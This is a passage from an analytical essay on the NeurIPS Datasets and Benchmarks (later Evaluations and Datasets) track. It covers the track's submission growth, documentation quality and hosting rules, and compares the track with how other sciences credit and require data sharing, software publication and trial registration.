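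The track had two deadlines in its first year, in June and August, so that authors could submit almost continuously. Its papers appeared in proceedings separate from those of the main conference. Vanschoren and Yeung called the track an "incubator", and separate proceedings presumably made it easier to try new rules without changing the main conference.

From the start, the track was open to audits of existing datasets as well as new ones. It was also open to papers on metrics and on better ways to collect data, even if the authors couldn't share the data itself. Authors had to accept responsibility for maintaining their data, but they got no further credit from the track for doing it.

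### Two years of fast growth

Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* that the track accepted 174 papers in its first year, over ten times as many as they had counted in a typical year before. The increase at NeurIPS probably overstates the increase in the field, because some of these papers would have appeared at other conferences without the track.

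The table's 2022 figures for the datasets track come from NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives the track's submission counts for 2023 to 2025 and its 2024 acceptance rate. The main-track totals up to 2024 come from Paper Copilot. The last column is the datasets track's share of all submissions to the two tracks.

| Year | Track submissions | Track acceptances | Track acceptance rate | Main-track submissions | Main-track acceptance rate | Track's share of submissions |
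|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 9,122 | 25.6% | 5.0% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | 10,411 | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 12,345 | 26.1% | 7.4% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | about 460 | 25.3% | 15,671 | 25.8% | 10.4% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | not given | not given | 21,575 | 24.5% | 8.5% |

Comparable figures for 2026 don't seem to be available yet.

Submissions to the datasets track fell by 8% in 2022, more than doubled in 2023 and rose by 84% in 2024, although NeurIPS describes them as having doubled every year until 2024. In 2025 they rose by only 10%, while main-track submissions rose by 38%, so the datasets track's share of the conference's submissions shrank. Over the whole period, datasets-track submissions grew by a factor of 4.1 and main-track submissions by a factor of 2.4.

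The organisers also made the track more like the rest of the conference. In 2022 they replaced the two deadlines with one, which may explain that year's small fall. According to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*, the track's papers have appeared in the main proceedings since 2022. In 2024 and 2025, the chairs brought its standards and procedures closer to the main track's, partly because benchmark and evaluation papers often fit either track.

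The most visible result of this alignment is the lower acceptance rate. A paper with an average chance of acceptance each time would have needed, on average, 2.7 submissions at the 2022 rate and four at the 2024 rate. The benefit is that it is now harder to dismiss the track as the easy way into NeurIPS.

### Better status or language models

The jump in 2023 looks like evidence that the incentives worked. NeurIPS (2022) still told authors submitting that year that their papers would appear in separate proceedings. Authors deciding whether to submit in 2023 could see that the track's papers now appeared alongside the rest of the conference's papers. The change probably made each acceptance worth more, because a hiring committee that sees "NeurIPS" on a CV may not notice which track a paper was in.

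But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the same two deadlines. Researchers had a new kind of system to test, and many could test it without training anything. Both explanations predict a jump in 2023, so the totals can't distinguish them.

A breakdown by topic would help test whether better status caused the growth, because computer vision and robotics should then have grown along with language. NeurIPS (2022) estimated that about 8% of that year's accepted papers in the track concerned natural language processing, compared with 23% for computer vision. For 2025, the organisers report more work on evaluating large language models but give no comparable percentages.

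ICLR provides a rough comparison because it has no separate track. Xu's team found that submissions to its datasets and benchmarks area grew about twice as fast as submissions overall between 2024 and 2026, so rapid growth does not require a separate track. The NeurIPS track may still have helped in 2021, when the subject was less fashionable, and it may have encouraged people to write benchmark papers that they later sent to ICLR.

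The slowdown in 2025 fits the incentive explanation better. The track had become harder to get into and was about to impose stricter dataset requirements, while interest in testing language models had not faded. Some authors may therefore have submitted to ICLR instead. The track could also have been approaching its natural size, as its chairs believe, and one year of slower growth isn't enough to tell.

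A more convincing test would be to count dataset papers, metric studies and audits at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for several years before and after 2021. If the NeurIPS track increased the total supply, its gains should be larger than any losses elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

### Whether methodology grew too

Most papers in the track introduce new datasets. Vanschoren and Yeung classified 55% of the papers accepted in the track's first year as introducing only datasets, 20% as introducing only benchmarks and 25% as doing both, so about 80% included a new dataset. In 2025 the figure was 84%.

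The number of papers without a new dataset is an upper limit on the number devoted purely to metrics, statistics or audits of existing tools. In 2021, about 35 papers had no new dataset. If the datasets track accepted papers at the same rate as the main track in 2025, it accepted about 490 that year, of which about 80 had no new dataset.

| Accepted papers in the track | 2021 | 2025 (estimated) | Growth |
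|---|---|---|---|
| With a new dataset | 139 | 410 | 2.9 times |
| Without a new dataset | 35 | 80 | 2.2 times |
| Main track, for comparison | 2,334 | 5,290 | 2.3 times |

On these figures, the number of papers without a new dataset grew about as fast as the main track, while the number of dataset papers grew faster. We would expect this if the track had rewarded datasets but done little more to encourage other work on evaluation methodology after its first year.

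The estimate is rough because the organisers changed how they classified papers. In 2022 they described about half the accepted papers as introducing datasets and the other half as presenting benchmarks. If none of the benchmark papers had new data, the track already had about 80 papers without a new dataset that year, and that number did not grow between 2022 and 2025. A benchmark on existing data isn't necessarily a study of evaluation, and a paper with a new dataset may contain a careful new metric or a useful statistical analysis, which these counts don't include.

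When the track's founders sorted the 2021 papers by topic, they put 15%, or about 26, under meta-analyses, ethics and explainability. Some of these were presumably studies of how the field evaluates its systems, but the category is too broad to show how many.

Since 2026, authors in the NeurIPS datasets track have had to name their main contribution type, and the choices include evaluation methodology, audits and datasets. NeurIPS could easily publish the number of papers submitted and accepted under each type, which would show for the first time whether the scarcer kinds of work are growing.

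### Stricter rules and weaker documentation

The best independent evidence on the quality of the track's datasets is *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024). Data curation means keeping data findable, understandable and usable over its whole life, which librarians and archivists have long done. Bhardwaj and colleagues turned the principles of librarians and archivists into an 18-item checklist that covers, among other things, a dataset's purpose, how its makers labelled it, and whether others can find and reuse it.

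Each item had a minimum standard, which a dataset passed or failed, and a standard of excellence. To meet the minimum for reliability, for example, authors had to describe what the data represented. To reach excellence, they also had to give others a way to verify that description. A dataset of screen recordings could fail the higher standard if nobody else could get the original videos.

The team assessed 60 datasets from the track. They used the first 30 to develop and test the checklist, so the main results come from the other 30, with ten from each year from 2021 to 2023. Two people scored each dataset and then discussed their disagreements.

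The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%. All 30 datasets came with an explanation of their purpose and why the data suited it, and they passed 93% of the assessments of how their makers had collected, processed and labelled the data. None passed on environmental footprint, which required an estimate of energy use or a similar figure, or on "context awareness", which required a statement of how the makers' own backgrounds might have shaped the data.

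Every dataset failed those two items, so none could pass more than 16 of the 18, or 89%. The best dataset came close to that limit. Some readers may think a statement about the makers' backgrounds is unnecessary, but the datasets would still differ widely without that item.

More worryingly, the median share of minimum standards met fell from 78% in 2021 to 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. The share of datasets with structured documentation, such as a standard questionnaire about their origins and uses, fell from 80% to 50%. NeurIPS had meanwhile added requirements on file formats, descriptions and long-term storage.

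With only ten datasets a year, the fall in structured documentation could easily be due to chance. If eight of ten had it in 2021 and five of ten in 2023, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in three without any real change. Bhardwaj and colleagues reasonably conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement.

The study also judged what authors wrote about their data without testing the data itself, and a dataset with excellent documentation can still have many wrong labels. Still, the result suggests that opening a respected venue for datasets did not by itself make authors document them better.

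Bhardwaj's team proposed that the track appoint reviewers who assess only documentation. By the end of their own assessments, each one took them about an hour. If 84% of the 1,995 submissions in 2025 had included a new dataset, assessing them all would have taken about 1,700 hours, or less than 40 minutes for each of the track's 2,680 reviewers that year. The reviewers would also need training, which would add to the time.

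### What automatic checks could enforce

The organisers automated part of the checking. Since 2025, authors have had to put new datasets on an established website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, or provide their own long-term hosting. They must also supply a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a standard format that software can read.

Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explained in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that reviewers had lacked a consistent way to assess datasets. The track had encouraged Croissant files in 2024, but many authors found them burdensome to make. By 2025, the main hosting websites could generate the files automatically, so the organisers required them.

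Most authors complied. Over 80% of the accepted papers hosted their data on one of four well-known websites, and another 13% used their own hosting. Some initial submissions had gaps; for example, 11.9% lacked information about the licence for using the data. The organisers also offered an optional extension for recording biases, sensitive content and how the data was collected, but very few authors used it.

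Authors largely supplied the information that NeurIPS required and could check, and largely left out what was optional, which suggests that incentives affected what they reported. The optional information may also have been harder to provide, because a website can generate a file size or a web address but not a description of a dataset's biases. But the authors had made the datasets themselves, so most should have been able to write a few sentences about the datasets' limits.

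In 2026 the organisers also made a minimal set of responsible AI metadata fields compulsory. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced an online editor to help authors fill them in. Software can detect an empty field, but a person has to judge whether a statement about bias is accurate, so the rule will probably produce many more statements about bias than careful investigations of it.

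In 2025, 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered surveys that the organisers ran after announcing their decisions. The answers suggest that people generally liked the stricter requirements.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Authors who found hosting their data straightforward | 82% |
| Authors who thought hosting and metadata rules effective in raising quality | 63% |
| Authors who thought the new requirements made reviews fairer or more thorough | 58% |
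| Authors who thought review quality still needed improvement | 25% |
| Reviewers who found the datasets easy to access | 77% |
| Reviewers who found the automatic metadata reports useful | 69% |
| Reviewers who did not inspect the data directly | 11% |

Less than 6% of reviewers answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious, so the true share who never looked at the data could be well above 11%. Authors whose papers were accepted may also have been more willing to respond and happier with the process. The survey also collected only opinions about quality, so repeating Bhardwaj's assessment on datasets from 2025 would show whether documentation itself improved.

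Some of the authors who were unhappy with their reviews complained that reviewers cared more about methodological novelty than real-world usefulness. A similar complaint had led to the track's creation. The organisers don't report how many authors complained about this, but a separate track evidently didn't eliminate the preference.

The hosting rules also affect how long a benchmark stays useful. A benchmark's maker can keep some questions private so that developers can't train on them. NeurIPS (2026) allows this but says the paper's main contribution should be the public part. The rule is reasonable, because reviewers and other researchers need to inspect the data. But it also excludes papers whose main contribution is a hidden test set, even if the hidden questions are what will keep the benchmark's scores meaningful.

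### Evaluation comes first in the 2026 name

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) gave two main reasons. The first is that researchers' conclusions often depend as much on what they measure, and under which assumptions, as on model design. The second is that many disagreements about whether a result holds up come from differences in how people ran or reported the evaluation.

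The organisers now describe evaluation as an object of scientific study. They welcome papers that show why a benchmark fails, compare different ways of running a test or repeat an earlier evaluation. They also invite researchers to "refine existing evaluation setups", so someone who repairs an old benchmark could publish a paper about the repair. Routine upkeep, such as fixing a few labels or keeping the code running, is still unlikely to be enough for a paper.

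Much of this was already allowed. The 2021 announcement mentioned audits and metrics, but most accepted papers presented datasets or benchmarks. Researchers may have written few audits, or reviewers may have rejected them. Authors also may not have realised that the track accepted audits, which is the problem a new name helps with most.

The track also now requires authors who offer training data to explain which claims the data can support and to show that it improves performance or some other measured quality. Review is now double-blind by default, except for datasets that authors can't anonymize. Hiding authors' names could help students in particular, since famous authors' benchmarks tend to attract more citations and may also have impressed reviewers more.

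The new scope will complicate comparisons with earlier years. The organisers expect it to attract some evaluation papers that would previously have gone to the main track. If the track has more methodology papers in 2026, part of the increase may be work of a kind that NeurIPS was already publishing in the main track.

### Journals and tracks for replications and critiques

Researchers can also publish audits and replications outside the datasets track. The most important alternative is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened in 2022. Its reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. A paper doesn't have to be especially novel or set a record.

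This rule suits evaluation methodology because a study confirming that a popular metric works could pass both tests, whereas the criteria in the NeurIPS track favour work that changes conclusions or exposes failures. However, journal papers earn less recognition in a field organised around conferences, and CSRankings gives departments no credit for them.

NeurIPS has reduced that disadvantage by letting researchers present journal papers at the conference, including 64 TMLR papers in 2026. The *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* (DMLR), from the same family of journals as TMLR, specialises in datasets and the study of data. It accepts submissions throughout the year, so researchers don't have to rush to meet a conference deadline.

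The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has encouraged people to repeat published experiments since 2018, became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) calls this an experiment. Authors must first get their paper accepted by TMLR, and the challenge's organisers then check only that it fits the track.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, compared with thousands in the main track. Judging by their titles, 14 re-examine a particular method or model. Two of these look at the same work on making neural networks easier to interpret, and another two look at the same method for making recommendations fairer, so the 14 papers cover only 12 methods or models. Independent repetitions are useful, but they reduce the number of different claims that are checked.

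None of the 16 seems to be mainly a dataset audit or a metric validation. One tests the reliability of web-browsing agents on existing benchmarks. The best paper award winner used AI agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers. If such agents make checking easier, audits like this could become much more common, but someone still has to confirm what the agents find.

The list also includes a critique of min-p, a way of choosing a language model's next word. ICLR had selected the original min-p paper for one of its few talks in 2025. Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues reanalysed the evidence and argued that min-p did not outperform older methods when all were tuned equally. Rendle's team had found the same problem in work on film ratings.

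Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. They argued that reviewers inevitably accept some mistaken papers and that conferences have no reliable way to correct them. Critics can publish in a journal, but their critique may reach far fewer people than the original talk. A dedicated track would give them comparable publicity and a publication that helps their careers.

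Such a track would need unusually careful reviewing. Critics could gain from exaggerating small errors, and the original authors know the work best but have an interest in defending it. Editors could let the original authors reply without letting them decide whether to publish the critique. A track that accepted only successful refutations would leave out replications that confirm a result. The reproducibility challenge has an advantage here, because TMLR's rule applies equally to refutations and confirmations.

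### Does a separate track lower the status of the work?

A separate track lets organisers choose suitable reviewers, insist on usable data and compare datasets with other datasets. In 2025 the track had 281 area chairs with about seven papers each, well below the load in the main track, so they should have had more time for papers on which the reviewers disagreed.

Review scores were less informative in the datasets track than in the main track. The track's chairs observed that reviewers rarely find a dataset technically incorrect, so most papers get fairly high scores. It is also hard to compare a dataset for a small specialised field with one for a popular task. The chairs asked senior area chairs to rank their papers and to explain in detail the merits of any that scored below the track's average of 4.25.

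That procedure gives a specialised dataset an advocate if reviewers undervalue it. But advocating for such a paper takes extra work, so it is easier to favour papers with high scores. The chairs want accepted papers to be important as well as correct. If reviewers judge importance by the likely number of users, the track will again favour popular tasks, which already have many benchmarks.

The main objection to a separate track is that it could make evaluation look like a lesser kind of research. Main-track reviewers may feel entitled to send evaluation papers elsewhere, and papers in the separate track name it at the foot of the first page. The separate proceedings of 2021 and the higher acceptance rate up to 2023 would have strengthened that impression. Both differences have gone, so the objection is weaker than it was when the track opened.

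Dataset papers can get fair reviews without a separate track. At ACL 2023, where organisers matched reviewers to types of contribution, papers offering data resources did about as well outside the resources track as inside it. NeurIPS could use the same matching within a single track. The main advantage of keeping two tracks would then be the special checks on data, which NeurIPS could apply to any paper that contains a dataset.

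Authors' choices between tracks could show which one they value more. NeurIPS gives the example of a project that tests language models on legal tasks. If the evaluation is the main contribution, the paper belongs in the datasets track, but if the findings lead to a better legal model, the authors can choose the main track. If many researchers added a small new method to an evaluation study just to qualify for the main track, that would suggest they still expect more credit for methods. It would also take time away from the evaluation.

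Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, or whether employers treat papers from the two tracks differently. The strongest evidence so far of equal status is that the papers share the same proceedings and that authors have kept submitting despite a lower acceptance rate. This evidence applies mainly to datasets and benchmarks, so a researcher planning an audit can't learn much from it about how her paper would fare.

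## How other sciences gave credit for data, instruments and software

NeurIPS gave people who make datasets a respected place to publish. Other sciences tried this earlier, and some also changed what counts in a researcher's career or refused to publish papers whose authors kept their data private. They rarely measured whether these changes led to more careful work, but they recorded who enforced the rules and how many researchers complied.

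### Papers about data and software

Universities and funders reward papers, so a simple way to credit researchers for a dataset is to let them publish a paper about it. *The data paper as a socio-linguistic epistemic object* (2021) explains that a data paper describes a dataset, how its makers produced it and where to find it. By 2015, over 100 journals accepted such papers.

*Scientific Data*, one of the best known data journals, opened in 2014. According to its *News and Opinion* page, its main type of article is meant to help others reuse data and to credit the people who share it. In its first five years the journal published over 750 of these articles, and more than 6,000 other papers cited them, about eight per article. As with machine learning datasets, a few data papers get most of the citations.

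A data paper gives users something to cite, which some of the medical imaging datasets in Heller's study lacked. But *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) found that data papers at MSR, a conference where researchers study records of how people develop software, typically received fewer citations than the conference's other papers. More than a third of the research that used the data appeared in top conferences and journals, so the low citation counts don't mean that the data was of little use.

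The *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS) does the same for programs. Authors submit a short description along with the software (*Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS)*, 2017). Reviewers check that the software works and has documentation, tests and a licence. If a submission needs major changes, they keep it under review until the authors make them or withdraw, rather than rejecting it. Reviewers like these would probably have caught most of the faults that stopped Chu's team from running 19 of 31 safety benchmarks as supplied.

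The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) published 111 articles in its first year, which began in May 2016. By autumn 2026, it had published 3,786, from roughly 7,100 submissions. JOSS accepts evaluation software but not trained machine learning models.

JOSS now has trouble telling how much work went into a submission. Five years ago it began to require "substantial scholarly effort", which meant roughly three months of a developer's time. *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* (Smith, 2026) points out that AI can now sometimes write that much code in three days. JOSS therefore wants to put more weight on human creativity and design. Benchmark reviewers face a similar problem, because a large set of questions is no longer good evidence of hard work.

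Publishing software hasn't solved the credit problem in every field. *On credit attribution and research software* (2026), a case study from particle physics, still argues that developers who make their code easy for others to use should be rewarded for the extra work instead of "fined".

Machine learning already has equivalents of these journals in the NeurIPS datasets track and DMLR. Both give researchers one citable paper when they release their work, but neither pays them to maintain it.

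### Does sharing data bring more citations?

Researchers might also benefit from releasing the data behind their ordinary papers. *Sharing Detailed Research Data Is Associated with Increased Citation Rate* (Piwowar, Day and Fridsma, 2007) studied 85 papers on cancer trials that used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Papers with public data got 69% more citations than the others, after adjusting for a few other differences between them.

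Piwowar and Vision (2013) revisited the question in *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage*, using 10,555 microarray studies, and found that open data was associated with only 9% more citations. They also repeated the 2007 analysis on a larger group of early cancer papers to see why the estimates differed so much.

| Papers | Adjusted for | Extra citations with public data | Margin of error |
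|---|---|---|---|
| 85 cancer trials (2007 study) | Date, journal and country | 69% | 18% to 143% |
| 308 early cancer papers | Date, journal and country | 47% | 6% to 103% |
| The same 308 papers | Also the number of authors and the last author's citation record | 18% | −17% to 66% |
| 10,555 studies on any subject | These and several other factors | 9% | 5% to 13% |

Much of the apparent gain in the cancer papers came from who wrote them. Researchers who are already well cited may share data more often, and their papers would attract more citations anyway. The 9% could shrink again if someone adjusted for something Piwowar and Vision couldn't measure, such as how good each paper was.

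Reuse of the data seems to explain only part of the gain. Piwowar and Vision checked 138 citations to papers whose data entered a public archive in 2005, and found that eight (6%) came from papers that had reused the data. They thought this was consistent with reuse being a major cause. But they also estimated that papers from 2004 and 2005 with public data got about 30% more citations, which means about 23% of the citations to those papers (30 of every 130) were extra. If 6% came from reuse, then reuse would account for roughly a quarter of the extra citations, though both figures are imprecise. The rest could come from greater visibility or trust, or from authors choosing to share the data behind their best work, in which case sharing wouldn't have caused those citations.

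Larger studies have the same weakness. *The citation advantage of linking publications to research data* (Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2020) found that articles from two open-access publishers, PLOS and BMC, got up to 25% more citations if they linked to data in a public archive, but the model implies that the gain was only about a third as large at PLOS. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) covered about 122,000 articles, most of them from PLOS, and found a gain of 4.3% from sharing data this way and no significant gain from sharing code. Both teams acknowledge that better or better-funded research might explain the extra citations.

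Christensen, Dafoe and colleagues (2019), in *A study of the impact of data sharing on article citations*, tried to avoid this problem by studying 17 journals that had started to require public data. Authors who published just after the change had to share their data whether or not they wanted to. Their articles got about as many citations over the next five years as articles published just before the change.

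That result can't rule out a small benefit, because many authors ignored the rules. On average, only 35% of the articles published under those rules had available data. If sharing raised an article's citations by 9%, rules with that level of compliance would have raised the average by at most 3%, which is within the study's margin of error of about 10% either way.

Christensen and colleagues also examined two journals that enforced their rules more strictly, one in economics and one in political science. The share of articles with public data rose from less than a quarter to about 70%, and sharing appeared to add 97 citations to an average of about 100. This is suspiciously large compared with the other estimates, and an analysis limited to economics gave 673 extra citations. The economics journal had also started to publish different kinds of articles at about the same time, so sharing may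 not have caused the increase.

A review, *The academic impact of Open Science*, finds the evidence for some benefit convincing but the reason unclear. Even if sharing causes all of a 9% gain, the reward is small. In the earlier invented example, a method paper took six months, so 9% more credit for it would justify about two weeks of work on the data, which is enough to upload and describe the files but not to check thousands of labels.

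### Products instead of publications

On 14 January 2013, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, renamed the "Publications" section of an applicant's record "Products". UC3's *NSF now allows data in biosketch accomplishments* (2012) quotes the new rule, under which applicants can list datasets, software, patents and copyrights as achievements, as well as publications.

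The text quoted in LaLIST's *NSF proposal award policies procedures guide* requires applicants to give full citation details for each product, including a web address or permanent identifier where practicable. UC3 therefore advised researchers to get a permanent identifier for their data. In *Nature*, Piwowar welcomed the new rule because it meant the NSF would no longer judge scientists only on their publications.

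The NSF's rule let applicants present a dataset as an achievement even if they had never published a paper about it. The NSF also limited the list to ten products, which helps someone with one widely used benchmark and few papers. But a dataset takes up a place that could go to a paper, so applicants will leave it out if they expect reviewers to prefer papers.

There seems to be no study of whether applicants with datasets or software won more grants after 2013. Machine learning researchers who apply to the NSF have worked under this rule for over a decade, but the NSF can't change how universities hire. In 2024, Rolnick's team still complained that hiring committees didn't know how to judge people who build datasets. A department could copy the idea by asking job candidates for their five most important contributions of any kind, which would also make it harder to count papers.

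### How a builder list works

Astronomers have a more direct way to reward people who build shared equipment. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) has mapped much of the sky with a telescope in New Mexico. Some of its scientists spent years on cameras and software while others used the results to write papers. The survey's publication policy, SDSS (2003), dealt with this through a list of "builders":

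1. A person qualifies by doing the equivalent of two years' full-time work on the survey's equipment, software, management or other shared needs.
2. Her institution nominates her and describes what she contributed. Being on the payroll for two years isn't enough.
3. A council of the participating institutions combines the nominations, and the survey's director approves them. Someone whose institution refuses to nominate her can appeal.
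4. A builder has the right to be an author of every scientific paper the policy covers. Each team shows its draft to the whole collaboration for three weeks, during which builders can ask to join.
5. She keeps this right permanently, even if she moves to an institution outside the survey.

The people who did the analysis and wrote the paper usually come first in the author list, in an order they choose. Everyone else follows alphabetically. Readers can see who did the analysis, and builders still get a publication.

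Unlike a data paper, a builder list keeps giving people credit for as long as others publish from the survey's new data. Maintenance work also counts. But the list suits people who do this work as their main job, because someone who spent one day a week on the survey's software would need ten years to qualify.

The policy works because the survey controls its data. It applies to papers that use data the survey hasn't yet released, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose access. Most machine learning benchmarks are public from the start, so their makers have nothing to withhold. BIG-bench offered its contributors authorship too, but only of the paper that introduced the benchmark. Extending authorship to later papers would also make each paper worth very little to each author in rankings that divide credit equally among authors.

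Astronomers have kept the idea for more than 20 years. The survey's fourth phase called these people "Architects", according to SDSS. LSST SSSC's *Publication policy* also allows a group preparing to study the solar system with the new Rubin Observatory to give Architect status to people who make data or software for it. This suggests that collaborations find such lists useful, but not that the lists attract more people to the work.

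SDSS's *Publication Policy* for the current phase requires references to technical papers on the instruments and software. This rule would be easier for machine learning to copy. A benchmark's licence could ask users to cite the people who corrected it as well as those who made it, and conferences could check that authors do.

### Compulsory sharing in genomics and structural biology

Geneticists made sharing a condition of funding. In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should release new DNA sequences every day, without waiting to publish a paper. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the agreement, traces the idea to biologists who had worked together on the genome of a worm. Daily sharing helped them check one another's results and coordinate the work. Many also feared that patents on genes would hold back research.

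The agreement became formal policy by early 1998. Its supporters had power over the laboratories because the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. Countries that wanted to stay in the project had to accept the agreement. The history describes the rule as flexible in practice but gives no overall compliance rate. The rule was probably easier to enforce than most sharing rules, since the project depended on a small number of laboratories that a few funders knew well.

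Structural biologists relied on journals instead. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, opened in 1971 with seven structures. *The data universe of structural biology* describes how scientists campaigned in the 1980s to make deposit compulsory, with almost 200 signing a petition. In 1989 their international union recommended that authors deposit the position of each atom. The measurements behind the structure were optional, and authors could delay their release. Journals gradually made the recommendation a requirement, and nearly all journals that publish such structures now enforce it.

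Depositing the measurements became normal too. *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) reports that 99.8% of the crystal structures submitted to the archive from 2011 to 2013 included both the model and the experimental data. This figure leaves out any published structures that never reached the archive, so it isn't a compliance rate for journals.

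The archive has let researchers re-examine old structures with better software, and it supplies material for CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures. But requiring scientists to share their work doesn't make them work carefully. The evidence that they hurry when they compete to publish a structure first comes from the same archive. Joosten and colleagues wanted authors to deposit structures before peer review so that reviewers could catch errors. Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues agreed in *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (2013), and noted that the archive had asked the main journals in 2010 to require a quality report with each manuscript.

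Rules that cover every kind of data have worked less well. PLOS has required authors to share their data since 2014, and by 2018 nearly 94% of its articles had a statement saying where the data was. But Colavizza and Hrynaszkiewicz's team found that only 20.8% of PLOS articles from 2017 and 2018 linked to data in a public archive. Over a third of all PLOS statements used the same standard sentence, saying that the data is in the paper and its supporting files.

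Requirements still achieved more than encouragement. When one group of BMC journals encouraged authors to say where their data was, about 4% of articles linked to an archive. After BMC made the statement compulsory, 12% of its articles linked to one. The two figures cover different years and different mixes of journals, so the rule may not explain all the increase. Some journals have also tried badges for papers with open data.

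Protein structures are easier to regulate because they go into one archive in a standard format. An editor only has to ask for the structure's identification number. By contrast, an editor who reads that all the data is in the supporting files has to open them to check.

Neither rule gave scientists much extra credit for sharing. Genome laboratories shared to keep their funding, and structural biologists shared to get their papers published. Because their competitors had to share too, nobody lost an advantage by doing so.

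NeurIPS's hosting rule is a close equivalent for new datasets, but machine learning has no general rule for the outputs of tested systems. A conference could require authors to deposit those outputs in one archive, in a standard format. This would make it easier to score them with a different metric and run significance tests. For a test set of 1,000 images, the file would contain only 1,000 labels. Some outputs would have to stay private because they reveal hidden test questions or patients' data.

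### What sustains psychometrics

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other psychological traits, is a field in which checking tests is a career. *Psychometrika*, one of its main journals, has published work on measurement methods since 1936. Three American professional associations jointly publish standards for educational and psychological tests. The 2014 edition asks for evidence that a score is valid for a particular use, and lists five kinds:

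- whether the questions cover the right material
- whether people answer them in the way the test's makers intended
- whether the answers to different questions fit together as expected
- how scores relate to other measures
- what happens when people use the test

The field survives largely because many organisations need its work. Students and professional bodies pay for exams every year, so a testing company can afford staff who check questions and keep scores comparable between versions. American employers also have a legal reason to validate tests. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose hiring and promotion requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the job. Federal guidelines from 1978 explain how an employer can show that a test is valid.

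An employer who fears a lawsuit will pay for a study even if it only confirms that a test works, but it is hard to present such a study as original at NeurIPS. A company that sells a test also has a reason to make it look good, so the *Mental Measurements Yearbook* has published outside experts' reviews of commercial tests since 1938.

Psychologists are often less careful with the questionnaires they use in their own research than with exams. In 2017, Jessica Flake, Jolynn Pek and Eric Hehman reviewed articles from a leading social psychology journal and found that they often gave little evidence that their questionnaires measured what they were meant to. The psychologists who use these questionnaires belong to the same discipline as the people who validate exams, and the methods have been in textbooks for decades. They mainly lack someone who will pay for validation or sue over a bad test.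 Mistakes in a research questionnaire also do less immediate harm than mistakes in an exam, so some of the difference is reasonable.

Machine learning researchers have borrowed psychometric ideas such as construct validity, but few people pay for benchmarks as they do for exams. Benchmarks are usually free to download and may be useful for only a year or two, whereas an exam can last for decades with new questions each year. Buyers of AI systems might be willing to pay, since they lose money if a misleading score leads them to choose the wrong system. But each buyer gains only a little from a better public benchmark, so they would probably have to share the cost.

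## How registration and results-blind review changed what other sciences publish

Studies that only confirm that a metric works are hard to publish in machine learning. In medicine and psychology, studies that find no effect are also hard to publish. Some journals in those fields now require researchers to register a plan before they see the results, and others decide before anyone sees the results whether to publish the study.

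### Registering a trial's outcome in advance

A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If researchers test a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of appearing to show a benefit, so at least one will do so about 22% of the time. If the researchers can choose their main outcome after seeing the data, they can choose one that appears to show a benefit and report the trial as a success.

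Registration is meant to prevent this. Before the trial, researchers enter its purpose, design and primary outcome (the one by which they will judge the treatment) in a public database that records the date. Reviewers and readers can later compare the paper with the entry. According to Chambers and Tzavella (2022) in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, a 1997 US law led to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, and by 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required registration for publication.

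The best-known evidence on what changed is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
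| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 | 16 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their investigators had been free to present that outcome as the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

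But the institute also became more involved in designing and running the trials in those years, and Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. They could largely rule out tougher comparisons as an explanation, since placebos were about as common in both periods.

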